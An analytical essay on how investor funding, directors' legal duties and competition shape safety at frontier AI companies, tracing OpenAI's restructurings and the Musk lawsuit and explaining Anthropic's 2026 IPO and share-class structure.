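# Commercial Incentives, Planning Horizons and Frontier AI Development

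## The question in dispute and the terms it needs

Commercial incentives are the rewards and penalties that a market attaches to a company's choices. In frontier AI development, which means building the most capable general-purpose systems, these incentives affect a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their leaders say they are developing the technology for the good of humanity. The companies also depend on enormous sums from investors who expect a return. Critics who see no way to reconcile the stated mission with the investors' expectations often call safe AI "incompatible with capitalism", a phrase that covers several different complaints.

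Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described the conflict in the autumn of 2026, before its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the general public. US law required it to describe itself and its risks before the sale. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against both the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors who do this will sometimes accept lower returns for shareholders. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) told readers that Anthropic might choose strategies that do not earn investors the most, because a trust can elect most of the board.

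Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $93.5 billion in total, in the offering Anthropic closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). How much they were agreeing to sacrifice for safety is debatable. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi thought the company had played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and wanted to sound as much like a normal business as it could.

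### What the money buys

AI companies sell access to their models through chatbot subscriptions and by charging customers by volume to run a model inside their own software. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits computer programs. According to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the Claude models are Anthropic's main source of income, and its revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

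A company has to train a model before it can sell it. In training, a program runs vast quantities of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the network's predictions. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, and the company pays for it before the model has any customers. Once the model is on sale, every answer it produces uses more chip time and power. The industry calls this computing capacity "compute". *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $9 billion in the first half of 2026, almost four times the figure a year earlier, and that computing cost a further $5 billion in the third quarter. The company took in $16.96 billion that quarter and still made an operating loss of $567 million.

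Most of the need for capital lies ahead. Zvi pointed out that by the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion in its lifetime and still had about $131 billion of it. The company has to finance its commitments to future spending on compute, which The Business Times put at nearly $900 billion. The security technologist Bruce Schneier argues in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* that a good part of this spending is a choice. In his view, companies constantly retrain models at the largest possible scale because the market rewards them for it, not because the technology requires it.

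### What directors owe, and to whom

A company's board of directors appoints and dismisses its chief executive and approves its largest decisions. Whose interests the directors must serve by law depends on the company's legal form.

Directors of an ordinary corporation owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. They must inform themselves before deciding and may not favour themselves. American courts seldom second-guess an honest business decision, so a board that delayed a risky model could defend the delay as good for the company's long-term value. Directors have less freedom when somebody offers to buy the company. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. He said the directors would have breached their duties by refusing Musk's offer, even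 if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public forum, because the offer was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. It may earn large profits but may not distribute them to owners, and its directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the organisation and its stated purpose. If they abandon that purpose, a state attorney general can take them to court. A nonprofit also cannot sell shares, which is how companies usually raise tens of billions of dollars.

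A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that can sell shares and pay dividends like any other. Its directors must balance shareholders' returns, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public purpose in its charter. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, supplies no formula for the balance. It treats directors as having done their duty if they made an informed decision, had no personal interest in it and stayed within what a person of sound judgment could approve. Only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue over the balance, though members of the public harmed by the product may have other legal claims. The PBC form therefore lets a board put safety ahead of profit but does little to compel it to. A PBC also does not have to make the yearly public filing with the US tax authority that a nonprofit does, as the software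 developer Simon Willison (2026) noted.

OpenAI completed its own conversion to a PBC in October 2025, according to Fortune (2026), while Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation. There is little precedent, and the listed PBCs that Boston 25 News names, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all much smaller than the two AI companies. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when pursuing the public benefit starts to cost money.

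### Four claims in one phrase

Legal duties are only part of the pressure on a company. People who call safe AI incompatible with capitalism usually treat four claims about the other pressures as one, though any of the four could be true if the others were false.

Raising money from investors may give them control over a company. A company that needs repeated rounds of funding has to please potential investors, and shareholders with enough votes can replace a board that does not please them. How strong this pressure is depends on who holds the votes and how badly the company needs more money. A company funded by its own revenue or a donor's gift would avoid it, however strong its competitors were. Anthropic's founders have limited shareholders' voting power by keeping 50.1 per cent of the ordinary votes among themselves, so public shareholders can never outvote them, as a columnist complained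 in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). But the founders cannot make anyone buy new shares, and legal experts told NPR, in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), that concern for the share price might cloud a decision such as delaying a risky model.

A separate complaint is that markets make planning horizons too short. A planning horizon is how far ahead a decision-maker counts costs and returns. Investors discount money that will arrive years from now, so a benefit due in several decades can count for almost nothing in a calculation made today. Such discounting doesn't require outside control, since a sole owner with no investors or rivals might discount the future just as steeply.

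Anthropic's listing is evidence against the crude claim that investors cannot look beyond the next quarter. They valued the company at around $1.5 trillion just after a loss-making quarter, and The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected it to spend its first years on the market asking them for patience while it burned billions. But these investors are waiting for profit, so their patience is not evidence that anyone will pay for a benefit that never turns into profit.

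The claim about unpaid harm concerns that gap. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so isn't reflected in its price. Factory smoke is the textbook example. For an AI company, it might be a cyberattack that a criminal carries out with the company's model against a hospital that isn't a customer. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* described a tension in the business itself, because its value depends on the spread of a technology that its own developers say could cause worldwide harm.

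Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the company had told investors at length what might go wrong for them but had told everyone else very little. Securities law requires companies to disclose the risks investors face, so the omission is weak evidence about Anthropic's intentions. It does show which risks a share price reflects. Zvi gave an extreme example when comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds. If AI kills everyone, the two perform identically, so that possibility gives an investor no reason to prefer one to the other. A company can cause harm it doesn't pay for even if the harm is immediate and the company has no rivals.

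Competition may also put cautious developers at a disadvantage. A company that spends three extra months testing a model gives its rivals three months to win its customers. Nonprofits racing for prestige or governments racing for military advantage would face the same pressure, even without investors. Kreps wonders whether Anthropic and OpenAI will rethink their guardrails as open-source Chinese models that will answer almost anything become stronger competitors. On Zvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow its development alone, and wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

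Keeping the claims apart matters in practice because they call for different remedies. Founders' votes can weaken investors' control, but they do not help the hospital. Legal liability gives a company a financial reason to avoid harm, even where its owners care only about money. Rules that bind every company remove the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Anthropic's share structure mainly addresses control, so the company is as exposed as any other to competitive pressure and to the temptation to cause harm it does not have to pay for.

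### Who holds which view

The Financial Times column *AI companies are just companies* predicts that AI companies will maximise shareholders' returns as far as the law allows, and will put profit ahead of their principles whenever the two conflict. Drawing on most of the claims above, it argues that investors will remove executives who are too cautious, that a company that puts safety first will fall behind technologically, and that corporations pay for the harm they do to others only when forced. According to the column, the profit motive and the common good align in most cases, and citizens must manage the remaining risks through law, above all through liability, so that investors lose money when safety fails. The prediction that investors will remove cautious executives is too strong for Anthropic, whose public shareholders cannot remove the founders, but the rest of the argument does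 not depend on it.

Some advocates of AI safety reach a similarly pessimistic conclusion without assuming that anyone loses a job. They argue that a company that wants to influence how AI develops has to stay at the frontier, because the best researchers and the latest knowledge are there. Staying there takes compute on a scale that only very large investors and technology firms provide. Those backers can choose among companies, and they will favour one that releases what it builds. Over time, the only companies left at the frontier will be those that behave like profit-maximisers, regardless of their charters. People who accept this argument expect internal safety policies to last only until they become expensive, and would rather work on legislation. They grant that safety often helps sales, since customers want a reliable product, but expect problems in races between companies and in fights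 over outside regulation.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that investors would abandon a company with a costly mission. Investors bought shares when Anthropic listed, and the prospectus set out a plan to sell a further $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. These investors may be willing to accept a mission that costs them money, or they may not expect it to cost much. The sale is consistent with both explanations, and only a decision that sacrifices substantial revenue could show which is right.

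Others in the field argue that profit can fund safety work better than charity can. Safety organisations that rely on grants depend on a few donors, and when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its charitable fund, which had supported AI safety work, collapsed too. Paying customers also quickly show an organisation whether its work is useful, and successful founders can use their wealth to fund more safety work. Their model is cybersecurity, where expensive breaches gave rise to an industry selling protection.

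Anthropic offers something similar on a far larger scale. A fund for public benefit is to receive at least 5 per cent of the company's shares, and the founders have promised to give away four-fifths of their fortunes, Boston 25 News reported. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the 5 per cent would be worth about $75 billion, but its value would rise and fall with the share price, so the fund's beneficiaries would gain an interest in the company's growth. The cybersecurity comparison is also limited, because cybersecurity customers buy protection for themselves. Few will pay to protect strangers unless the law makes them liable for the strangers' losses, so a market for safety works best where such liability already exists.

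Schneier wants to separate AI's technical problems from its market problems. A model that mixes up facts has a technical fault. Incentives determine whether an AI assistant gives a doctor more time with each patient or lets the practice's managers fire four doctors and give their patients to the fifth. He cites Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions trained on licensed data using public computers and hydropower, as evidence that other arrangements are possible. Apertus does not compete with the most capable commercial systems, so it remains unclear whether public money could sustain work at the frontier.

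Schneier would make companies pay the energy and environmental costs of AI, tax their profits adequately, enforce antitrust law strongly and extend directors' duties beyond majority shareholders. PBC law already extends those duties, though weakly, for companies that choose PBC status. His antitrust proposal is in tension with the worry about competition, because more rivals put more pressure on companies to hurry, and competition law can obstruct companies that want to slow down together. This would trouble him less than most people, because he thinks pledges to scale back are futile.

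Anthropic's founders deny that they have to choose between their mission and commercial success. They say devotion to the mission is a competitive advantage because it attracts talented staff and keeps the company on its most valuable work, according to the Greek business site newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. Accidents would also cost them money. The company warns that a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

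This gives a profit-seeking company a real motive to prevent harms that the public will notice and trace to AI. The motive is weaker for harms that build up slowly or that nobody can trace. It is also weaker than it looks for the most careless developer, because every rival would share the cost of its accident. Anthropic's founders concede part of the difficulty. According to newmoney, they list among the risks for investors that competitive pressure, the departure of senior staff or very fast growth could pull the company away from its mission.

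## How the need for money changed OpenAI

OpenAI has changed its legal form twice. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, added a for-profit arm for investors in 2019 and turned that arm into a public benefit corporation in 2025, with the nonprofit still formally in charge. Each time, it needed more money than its existing form could raise, and investors obtained something that the nonprofit had reserved for the public. The history is unusually well documented because a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of the founders, brought years of private emails into court.

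### Donations and a quarrel over control

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a tax-exempt research organisation funded by donations. Its certificate of incorporation committed it to technology that would benefit the public. According to the Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), the founders chose this form partly to direct the development of AI without a duty to maximise profit. They announced pledges of $1 billion, but donors gave about $130 million, including $38 million from Musk, and received no shares in return.

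By 2017 the founders had concluded that donations would fall far short of what they needed. Their experiments got better results with more compute, and they expected to need billions of dollars a year. Few donors give on that scale. Investors might provide that much in exchange for a share of future profits, but a nonprofit has no shares to sell. The founders therefore discussed setting up a for-profit company.

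They fell out over who would control it. In emails later included in the court record, Musk asked for a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. In September 2017 Sutskever wrote to him, for himself and Brockman, that these terms could give one man absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Musk replied that they could start something of their own or carry on as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding them until they committed to staying. Early in 2018 he proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The others refused, and he left the board.

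The evidence reflects poorly on both sides. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over the case, saw signs that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. Jurors also heard about Brockman's personal journal, where he wrote in November 2017 that professing commitment to the nonprofit would be a lie if the founders switched to a for-profit form three months later. He had also asked himself what would get him to $1 billion.

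These documents show that OpenAI's founders already wanted a commercial company in 2017, when it had no investors, and were bargaining over who would own it. Pressure from investors therefore does not fully explain how the charity changed. The founders needed capital because they wanted to build the most capable systems, and some of them also hoped to become rich.

### Returns capped at a hundred times

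In March 2019 OpenAI opened a for-profit subsidiary to investors, saying it would need to spend billions of dollars in the coming years on computing, staff and supercomputers. Employees moved into the subsidiary and received equity, which gave them a share in its future profits. The nonprofit's board governed both organisations.

OpenAI called the arrangement a capped profit. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. The partnership agreement put the charitable purpose ahead of profit, and the company's website advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI also excluded AGI from its commercial licences, so that the nonprofit would control the most valuable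 thing the company hoped to make.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In return, OpenAI agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud and made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling new AI products. Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Much of that money apparently took the form of credits for Microsoft's cloud.

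On paper the nonprofit had given up little. The cap on returns, at 100 times the investment, would affect investors only if the company succeeded on an extraordinary scale, and the board kept its authority over everything else. In practice, though, many employees now stood to make a fortune, whereas before 2019 nobody who worked at OpenAI got richer when the organisation did. OpenAI also came to depend on an investor for the computers it needed.

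### The board's power in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. It had clear legal power to do this. Its directors owed their duties to the mission, most held no stake in the company, and investors had no vote on the matter. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but gave no examples.

Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft offered him and Altman jobs, then promised positions to any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

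The remark about destroying the company was defensible. A nonprofit exists to serve its purpose, and closing a dangerous laboratory might do that better than keeping it open. But the staff would have taken their knowledge to Microsoft, an ordinary corporation, and continued there, so the board could have ruined OpenAI without stopping the work.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the board's defeat to "superstakeholders", meaning employees or suppliers who are essential to a company and also hold a large stake in its profits. Most designs for protecting a social mission guard against shareholders, in line with Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's theory that fear of a takeover pushes listed companies towards profit. OpenAI's founders took this approach by denying investors control of the board, but then paid their researchers and Microsoft partly in claims on future profit.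 An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can sell their shares, but OpenAI's staff and Microsoft could stop the company from functioning.

Start-ups pay in equity because they have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them. Employees on a fixed salary usually prefer a stable employer, since they could lose their jobs if a risky strategy fails and would earn no more if it succeeds. Equity makes employees more willing to accept risk because it gives them a share of the gains. AI researchers also have little to fear from a company's collapse, because rivals will hire them.

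OpenAI's staff had large sums at stake when the board dismissed Altman, because they were waiting to sell some of their shares. The dismissal led outside investors to pull out of such purchases and consider marking the equity down to zero. After Altman returned, a sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The Harvard Law Review chapter gives this gain as nearly 300 per cent, but the figures work out at about 176 per cent. Microsoft had leverage through its servers, and Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would effectively stop if Microsoft cut them off.

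This account is openly speculative, and the board's handling of the dismissal offers a competing explanation. The board told staff, customers and Microsoft almost nothing that could justify the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for it, said in 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that the directors had prepared in secret because they expected Altman to mobilise people against them. If they had explained their reasons at once, they might have kept the support of some staff.

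A law firm's review for the new board concluded in March 2024 that Sam Altman's dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and was not caused by concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The new board published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. If the conclusion is right, employees were not choosing between their shares and a specific warning of danger, so their behaviour in November 2023 is a poor guide to what they would do if a board gave them such a warning.

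Loyalty could also account for the letter. Some employees had joined OpenAI to work with Altman and Brockman, and many presumably thought the company would serve its mission better with them. Pressure from colleagues may have added signatures once most of a team had signed. Sutskever voted for the dismissal and then signed the letter against it. He held equity both times, so equity alone cannot explain his change of mind, although by the time he signed, the company's collapse had become likely. Evidence on whether employees with little equity signed as readily as those with a lot would help separate money from loyalty, but nobody has published it.

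These explanations concern why the staff wanted Altman back. Whatever their reasons, the staff could prevail because Microsoft had the money and computers to employ them, and the board could not replace either. A better explanation from the directors might have reduced the number of people who threatened to leave, but it would not have helped the board if most of them had still done so.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests paying staff in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals. Such shares typically depend on three years' performance, but some harms from AI may take decades to appear, and few recruits would accept a much longer wait. Someone must also judge whether the company has met the goals, and a board that has drifted from the mission would be a bad choice.

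Another idea is to issue unusual types of bonds. One type would not require repayment if the company met its social goals, and another would turn into shares if the founders abandoned those goals. OpenAI could then have used the proceeds to pay researchers in cash. But it would be hard to find enough investors willing to accept lower returns for the sake of a mission to fund AI development. OpenAI had created its for-profit arm because there were too few donors of that kind.

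### The investors' conditions in 2024

Altman's dismissal and return started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Investors had reason to want a change, because a board they did not elect had nearly wiped out their investment over a weekend.

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. It expected to lose about $5 billion that year, so the money would not last long. The investors could turn their investment into debt if OpenAI did not convert its for-profit arm into a more conventional company within two years.

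That clause gave investors influence over OpenAI's structure without giving them a vote. A company must repay its lenders or risk bankruptcy, whereas shareholders have no right to their money back. The nonprofit's board could still refuse to convert the company, but OpenAI would then owe $6.6 billion while still making losses.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to restructure, saying that investors at this scale needed conventional shares and a less custom-made structure than the one it had used since 2019. The for-profit arm would have become a public benefit corporation (PBC) and run the business. The nonprofit would have lost control of the company but received shares that made it wealthy, and it would have hired staff to pursue charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, described the result as a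 typical PBC alongside a separate nonprofit with no explicit connection to AI safety.

In March 2025 OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The round could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by the end of the year.

In February 2025, Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for the assets the nonprofit controlled. The board refused, but the offer still made it harder for OpenAI to buy the nonprofit out cheaply, because charity law barred the directors from handing over its assets for less than they were worth.

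In May 2025, OpenAI gave up its plan to end nonprofit control after discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Investors had threatened to withhold money unless OpenAI restructured, but either attorney general could have gone to court to block the conversion, because OpenAI has its headquarters in California and is incorporated in Delaware.

### What the nonprofit kept and what it sold

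OpenAI completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025. Its for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, and its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. *Built to benefit everyone*, by OpenAI's board chair Bret Taylor (2025), valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion. The stake was about 26 per cent of the company, and the Foundation had a right to more shares if OpenAI reached a valuation milestone. Microsoft received about 27 per cent, worth around $135 billion (Fortune, 2025).

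The Foundation also holds special Class N shares, which let it appoint and remove the PBC's directors. It therefore controls the board while owning about a quarter of the company. The California Attorney General (2025) secured a condition that prevents the PBC from changing its charter in ways that would disproportionately harm the rights attached to these shares.

Another of California's conditions requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. This goes further than the balancing that PBC law requires.

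The Delaware Attorney General (2025), Kathleen Jennings, hired a financial adviser and said her review had focused on putting the safety mission first, keeping the nonprofit in control and treating it fairly in the transaction. A safety committee on the nonprofit's board can stop a product's release. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors were to be people who did not also sit on the PBC's board. The two attorneys general also obtained regular meetings with OpenAI and advance notice of major changes.

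In exchange, the nonprofit gave up its claim to the profits above the cap. This trade benefits the nonprofit if total payouts are low and hurts it if they are high. Suppose, to simplify, that the caps on all investors and employees added up to $1 trillion. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received nothing from the first $1 trillion of payouts and everything after that. With a 26 per cent stake, it receives $260 billion from the first $1 trillion. The two arrangements are worth the same when total payouts reach about $1.35 trillion, and beyond that the old terms are better for the nonprofit. At $10 trillion, it would have received $9 trillion under the cap, compared with $2.6 trillion from its shares.

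OpenAI has not published a total for its caps, and the example leaves out the right to extra shares and any dilution of the 26 per cent when the company issues new ones. Still, it shows that the nonprofit now stands to receive much more than before if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success, and less if AI generates the enormous wealth that the cap was meant to capture for everyone.

OpenAI also gave up part of its claim on AGI. Under the 2019 terms, investors' licences did not cover AGI. Under the 2025 agreement, Microsoft has access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including AGI models. An independent panel would verify whether a model is AGI. In return, Microsoft lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. OpenAI could then buy compute elsewhere, which reduced Microsoft's power as a superstakeholder. The leverage of OpenAI's employees did not shrink in the same way, because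 they still held equity and rivals still wanted to hire them.

The change that attracted most attention outside legal circles was the removal of the word "safely" from the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings. For some years the filings had described the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", free of any need to generate a financial return. The filing for 2024 gives it as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". This version also drops the phrase about financial return, which bears more directly on the company's finances. The new wording is close to the mission in OpenAI's 2018 charter, so the deletion of "safely" is weak evidence of a sudden change of purpose. The legally binding conditions on safety matter more than the summary in a tax form.

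Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit business. The board tried to impose its judgment in November 2023 and failed, which arguably supports him. The 2025 conditions give a state official a legal reason to intervene on the directors' side, which they lacked in 2023. But officials cannot make researchers stay, and no dispute has yet shown whether their support would be enough.

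### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had broken a promise to keep the organisation a nonprofit and had enriched themselves at the charity's expense. He accused Microsoft of helping them. He sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI replied that Musk, who had founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023, was trying to sabotage a competitor.

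Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a charitable purpose on terms that bind the recipient. If Musk's donations had created one, OpenAI would not have been free to redirect them. When the judge refused in 2025 to halt the restructuring while the case went ahead, she wrote that whether such a trust existed "remains a toss-up", Law360 reported.

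After a three-week trial, a jury of nine deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The first question on the verdict form was whether the time limit barred each claim, and jurors were instructed not to consider the merits if it did, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026). So they never decided whether OpenAI had broken a trust or whether Microsoft had helped it do so. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

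The time limits for Musk's lawsuit reached back to 2021 or 2022, depending on the claim. OpenAI had publicly launched its for-profit arm in 2019, so it could argue that Musk knew, or should have known, about the change long before he sued. The outcome did not settle whether the change was lawful. Reports that a court had approved OpenAI's conversion were wrong, as was Musk's claim that "there is no question" the company's leaders had stolen a charity.

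Musk said he would appeal, but American federal courts generally allow an appeal only when a whole case has ended, and other claims in this one were still pending. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a final judgment on the dismissed claims so that he could appeal at once. Mondaq's account, which runs to 10 August, records no decision on that request and no formal notice of appeal. On 26 November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that Musk had said he would appeal.

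In the remaining claims, Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft restrained competition through exclusive licences and supplies of compute, and by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing rivals. Gonzalez Rogers doubted these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for further argument and appointed a mediator. In two separate cases, xAI has appealed against the dismissal of a trade secrets lawsuit, and Musk's companies are suing OpenAI in Texas on antitrust grounds, with a trial due in March 2027.

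### Could a nonprofit have raised the money?

OpenAI's lawyers told the court that it had made no binding promise to remain purely a nonprofit, and that developing advanced AI required billions of dollars in compute and long-term investment, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). OpenAI's fundraising supports the second point. It raised $122 billion in one round in March 2026, more than 900 times what donors had given it. Even the most generous philanthropists could not easily have matched that.

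The company also argued that the nonprofit had gained from the arrangement. Daniel Hemel and John Coates, law professors at New York University and Harvard, told the court that OpenAI's for-profit venture with Microsoft did not concern them. CBS News reported testimony that the venture had generated roughly $200 billion in value for the nonprofit. If OpenAI had remained a small charity, it would have had far less to spend on its mission.

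Critics accept that OpenAI needed large sums, but argue that this was because it chose to build the largest models and compete for customers, which its mission did not obviously require. They say a nonprofit that wanted AI to benefit everyone could have studied safety, tested other companies' systems or published its research without trying to build the most advanced models. OpenAI's defenders reply that an organisation without frontier models would have little influence over how others build them, though there is no way to test what would have happened if OpenAI had chosen differently.

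Even if OpenAI had to raise this money, it may not have had to make every concession. In December 2024 it presented issuing conventional shares and ending nonprofit control as parts of one plan. Investors later put $122 billion into OpenAI while its nonprofit still appointed the directors. Legal control by a nonprofit therefore did not prevent the company from raising money on an unprecedented scale.

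Investors may have accepted the nonprofit's control because the safety conditions did not trouble them, or because Sam Altman's return after the board fired him in November 2023 had convinced them that the nonprofit could not use its power. OpenAI's claim that it had to remove the cap on returns is plausible but untested. It switched to uncapped shares in 2025, before the $122 billion round, and no company has tried to raise a comparable amount with a cap in place.

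### The postponed listing

The March 2026 funding round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*, which put Brockman's stake at about $30 billion. The company still needed more money, having lost $39 billion in 2025, according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026). A stock market listing would have given it access to a much larger pool of money.

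OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of its IPO prospectus in June 2026. The company said it had not decided when to list and that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. Altman told Fortune in September that 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment" to list, because the company had to work on safety, alignment, and cooperation with governments and the rest of the industry. At the end of the month he said OpenAI would not hurry to list until it could "make confident safety decisions".

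Safety was probably not the only reason for delaying the IPO. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, though she left open an earlier date if business improved enough. She also said the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). The company was already leaning towards 2027 before Altman gave safety as the reason. The delay may still help the board to be cautious, because a private company does not have to defend each decision to stock market investors.

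OpenAI still had to please investors while it stayed private. It turned again to the technology companies, sovereign wealth funds and mutual funds that had financed it before. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that by 1 December it was seeking no more than $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected. The lower valuation would dilute existing owners only slightly more, since $20 billion would buy about 1.6 per cent of the company instead of 1.4 per cent. The missing $10 billion matters more because OpenAI is losing money, and it would have to make up the difference from revenue, another private round or the listing it had just put off.

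## How Anthropic tries to limit what investors can decide

Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026, a step OpenAI had put off. Anyone can buy shares in a listed company, and a buyer who gains a majority of the votes can replace directors and change how the company behaves. In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explained how this can happen against the wishes of most shareholders. Anthropic's share structure is easiest to understand as a response to their argument.

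### Why decent shareholders sell

A hypothetical chemical company has a million shares, each owned by a different person. The company treats its waste and is worth $90 a share. If it dumped the waste into a river, it would be worth $100 a share, and people downstream would suffer $20 million of harm.

A bidder who plans to dump the waste offers $95 for every share if more than half of the shareholders accept. American law usually lets a bidder who wins control force out the remaining shareholders, and he says they will get only $94. If the bid succeeds, the shareholders gain about $5 million in total, the bidder gains about the same, and the people downstream lose $20 million.

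One of the shareholders cares a little about strangers: a dollar of harm to them bothers her as much as losing a tenth of a cent herself. If she could decide for the whole company, she would count the damage as a loss of $20,000 and turn down the extra $5. But she owns one share in a million. If the odds that her share decides the bid are also one in a million, refusing prevents $20 of harm on average, which she counts as two cents. If the bid succeeds without her, refusing costs her a dollar, so she sells, as does everyone who thinks the same way.

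Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift. It can happen without a takeover bid, because managers who fear one can protect their jobs by dumping the waste themselves. Hart and Zingales propose letting shareholders vote on company policy. A shareholder who votes against her conscience gains nothing unless her vote decides the outcome, and in that case she is choosing for the whole company.

For an AI company, the equivalent of dumping waste might be releasing a model before its safety tests are finished. Instead of adopting Hart and Zingales's remedy, Anthropic keeps most decisions out of ordinary shareholders' hands. This protects safety better than their remedy would if those shareholders care only about money, but less well if many of them care about safety.

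### Five classes of share

A normal share gives its owner a claim on profits and a vote. Anthropic separates the two. It lists five classes of stock on the cover of the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
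| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than those founders | Certain limited matters | No |

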